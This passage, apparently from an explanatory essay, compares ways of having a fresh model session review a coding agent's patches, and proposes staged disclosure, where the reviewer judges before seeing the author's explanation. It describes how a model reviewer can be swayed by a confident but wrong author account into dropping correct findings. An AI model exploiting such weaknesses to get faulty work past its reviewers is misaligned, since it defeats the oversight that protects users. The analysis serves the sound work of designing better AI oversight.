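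Here, both rates rise by 10 percentage points, so the threshold is 900/100 × 1, or 9. If 20 of the 1,000 patches were faulty and the rates stayed the same, the threshold would be 980/20, or 49. If half were faulty, it would be 1. So as a team's coding agent improves, an isolated reviewer that used to be worthwhile may start to do more harm than good.

Running the reviews is an additional cost. If each isolated review cost $20 more than one in the original session, the 1,000 reviews would cost an extra $20,000, or $2,000 for each additional fault caught.

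Showing the reviewer the original request could change the result considerably. The table adds two hypothetical cases in which a fresh session receives both the request and the artifact. In both, knowing what the user wanted prevents most of the extra false rejections. It also helps the reviewer notice omissions in the favorable case, but in the unfavorable case the reviewer concentrates on the request and misses some other faults.

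| Reviewer | Faulty patches caught (of 100) | Good patches rejected (of 900) | Better than the original session if a missed fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original session | 50 | 90 | – |
| Fresh session, artifact only | 60 | 180 | 9 false rejections |
| With requirements, favorable case | 65 | 100 | 0.67 false rejections |
| With requirements, unfavorable case | 55 | 100 | 2 false rejections |

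Even in the unfavorable case, the reviewer with the requirements misses 5 more faults than the fully isolated reviewer but avoids 80 false rejections. It is therefore the better choice unless a missed fault is more than 16 times as bad as a false rejection.

Real reviewers may not behave like either case. In Song's first experiment, fresh sessions scored lower with the request than without it. But those artifacts were short and self-contained, and requirements may matter more for a patch to a large program. A team can test this by running reviews with and without the request on a sample of its own patches, including plenty of correct ones.

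### Staged disclosure

In staged disclosure, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the author's account. This is an alternative to hiding the account or showing it from the start. After the Mayfield case, investigators recommended that fingerprint examiners work in a similar order. For a code patch, staged disclosure could work as follows.

| Stage | What the reviewer receives | What the pipeline records |
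|---|---|---|
| First judgment | original request, patch, codebase and test results | findings and a verdict |
| Response to the author | the author's explanation | findings added or withdrawn, with evidence from the code |
| Disputed findings | each withdrawn finding and the evidence against it, for a new reviewer or a person | final decision |

The record keeps the author's account from influencing the first search for faults and shows what changed afterwards. If the reviewer withdraws a finding because the author pointed to a check in another file, someone can look at that file. A finding should stand if the only reason to withdraw it is that the author seemed confident.

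In the favorable case above, the reviewer caught 65 faulty patches and rejected 100 good ones. Suppose that after reading the explanations, it withdraws 60 of the false rejections but also 5 of the correct ones. It now catches 60 faults and rejects 40 good patches. The second stage is worthwhile if a missed fault does less harm than 12 false rejections. For more harmful faults, the team could keep the first verdict or send every withdrawal to a person.

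When the reviewer is a model, the second stage could go wrong in the two opposite ways that Kumaran and colleagues saw in Gemma. The model might stick to a false alarm because its first verdict appears in its own earlier turn, or it might drop a correct finding too easily because the author's explanation contradicts it. Running the second stage in a new session, with the findings attributed to an unnamed reviewer, would remove the first problem but could make the second worse.

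Experiments have tested parts of this procedure with models. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma commit to an answer before it saw any advice, but the advice was a single letter with no argument. In Song's second experiment, the later reviewer saw answers from a session playing the author but couldn't withdraw any of the first reviewer's findings. Schmalbach's reviewers received the agent's report together with the code. None of these experiments compared staged disclosure with showing the same explanation from the start, so they can't show whether the order improves a model's review.

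Researchers could make that comparison by giving the same reviewers the same patches with no explanation, with an explanation from the start, or with one after the first verdict. Some patches would be faulty, and some explanations would be confident but wrong. Besides measuring recall and false rejections, the researchers would need to count how many correct findings the reviewers withdrew, because staged disclosure should help most when a faulty patch comes with a persuasive explanation.
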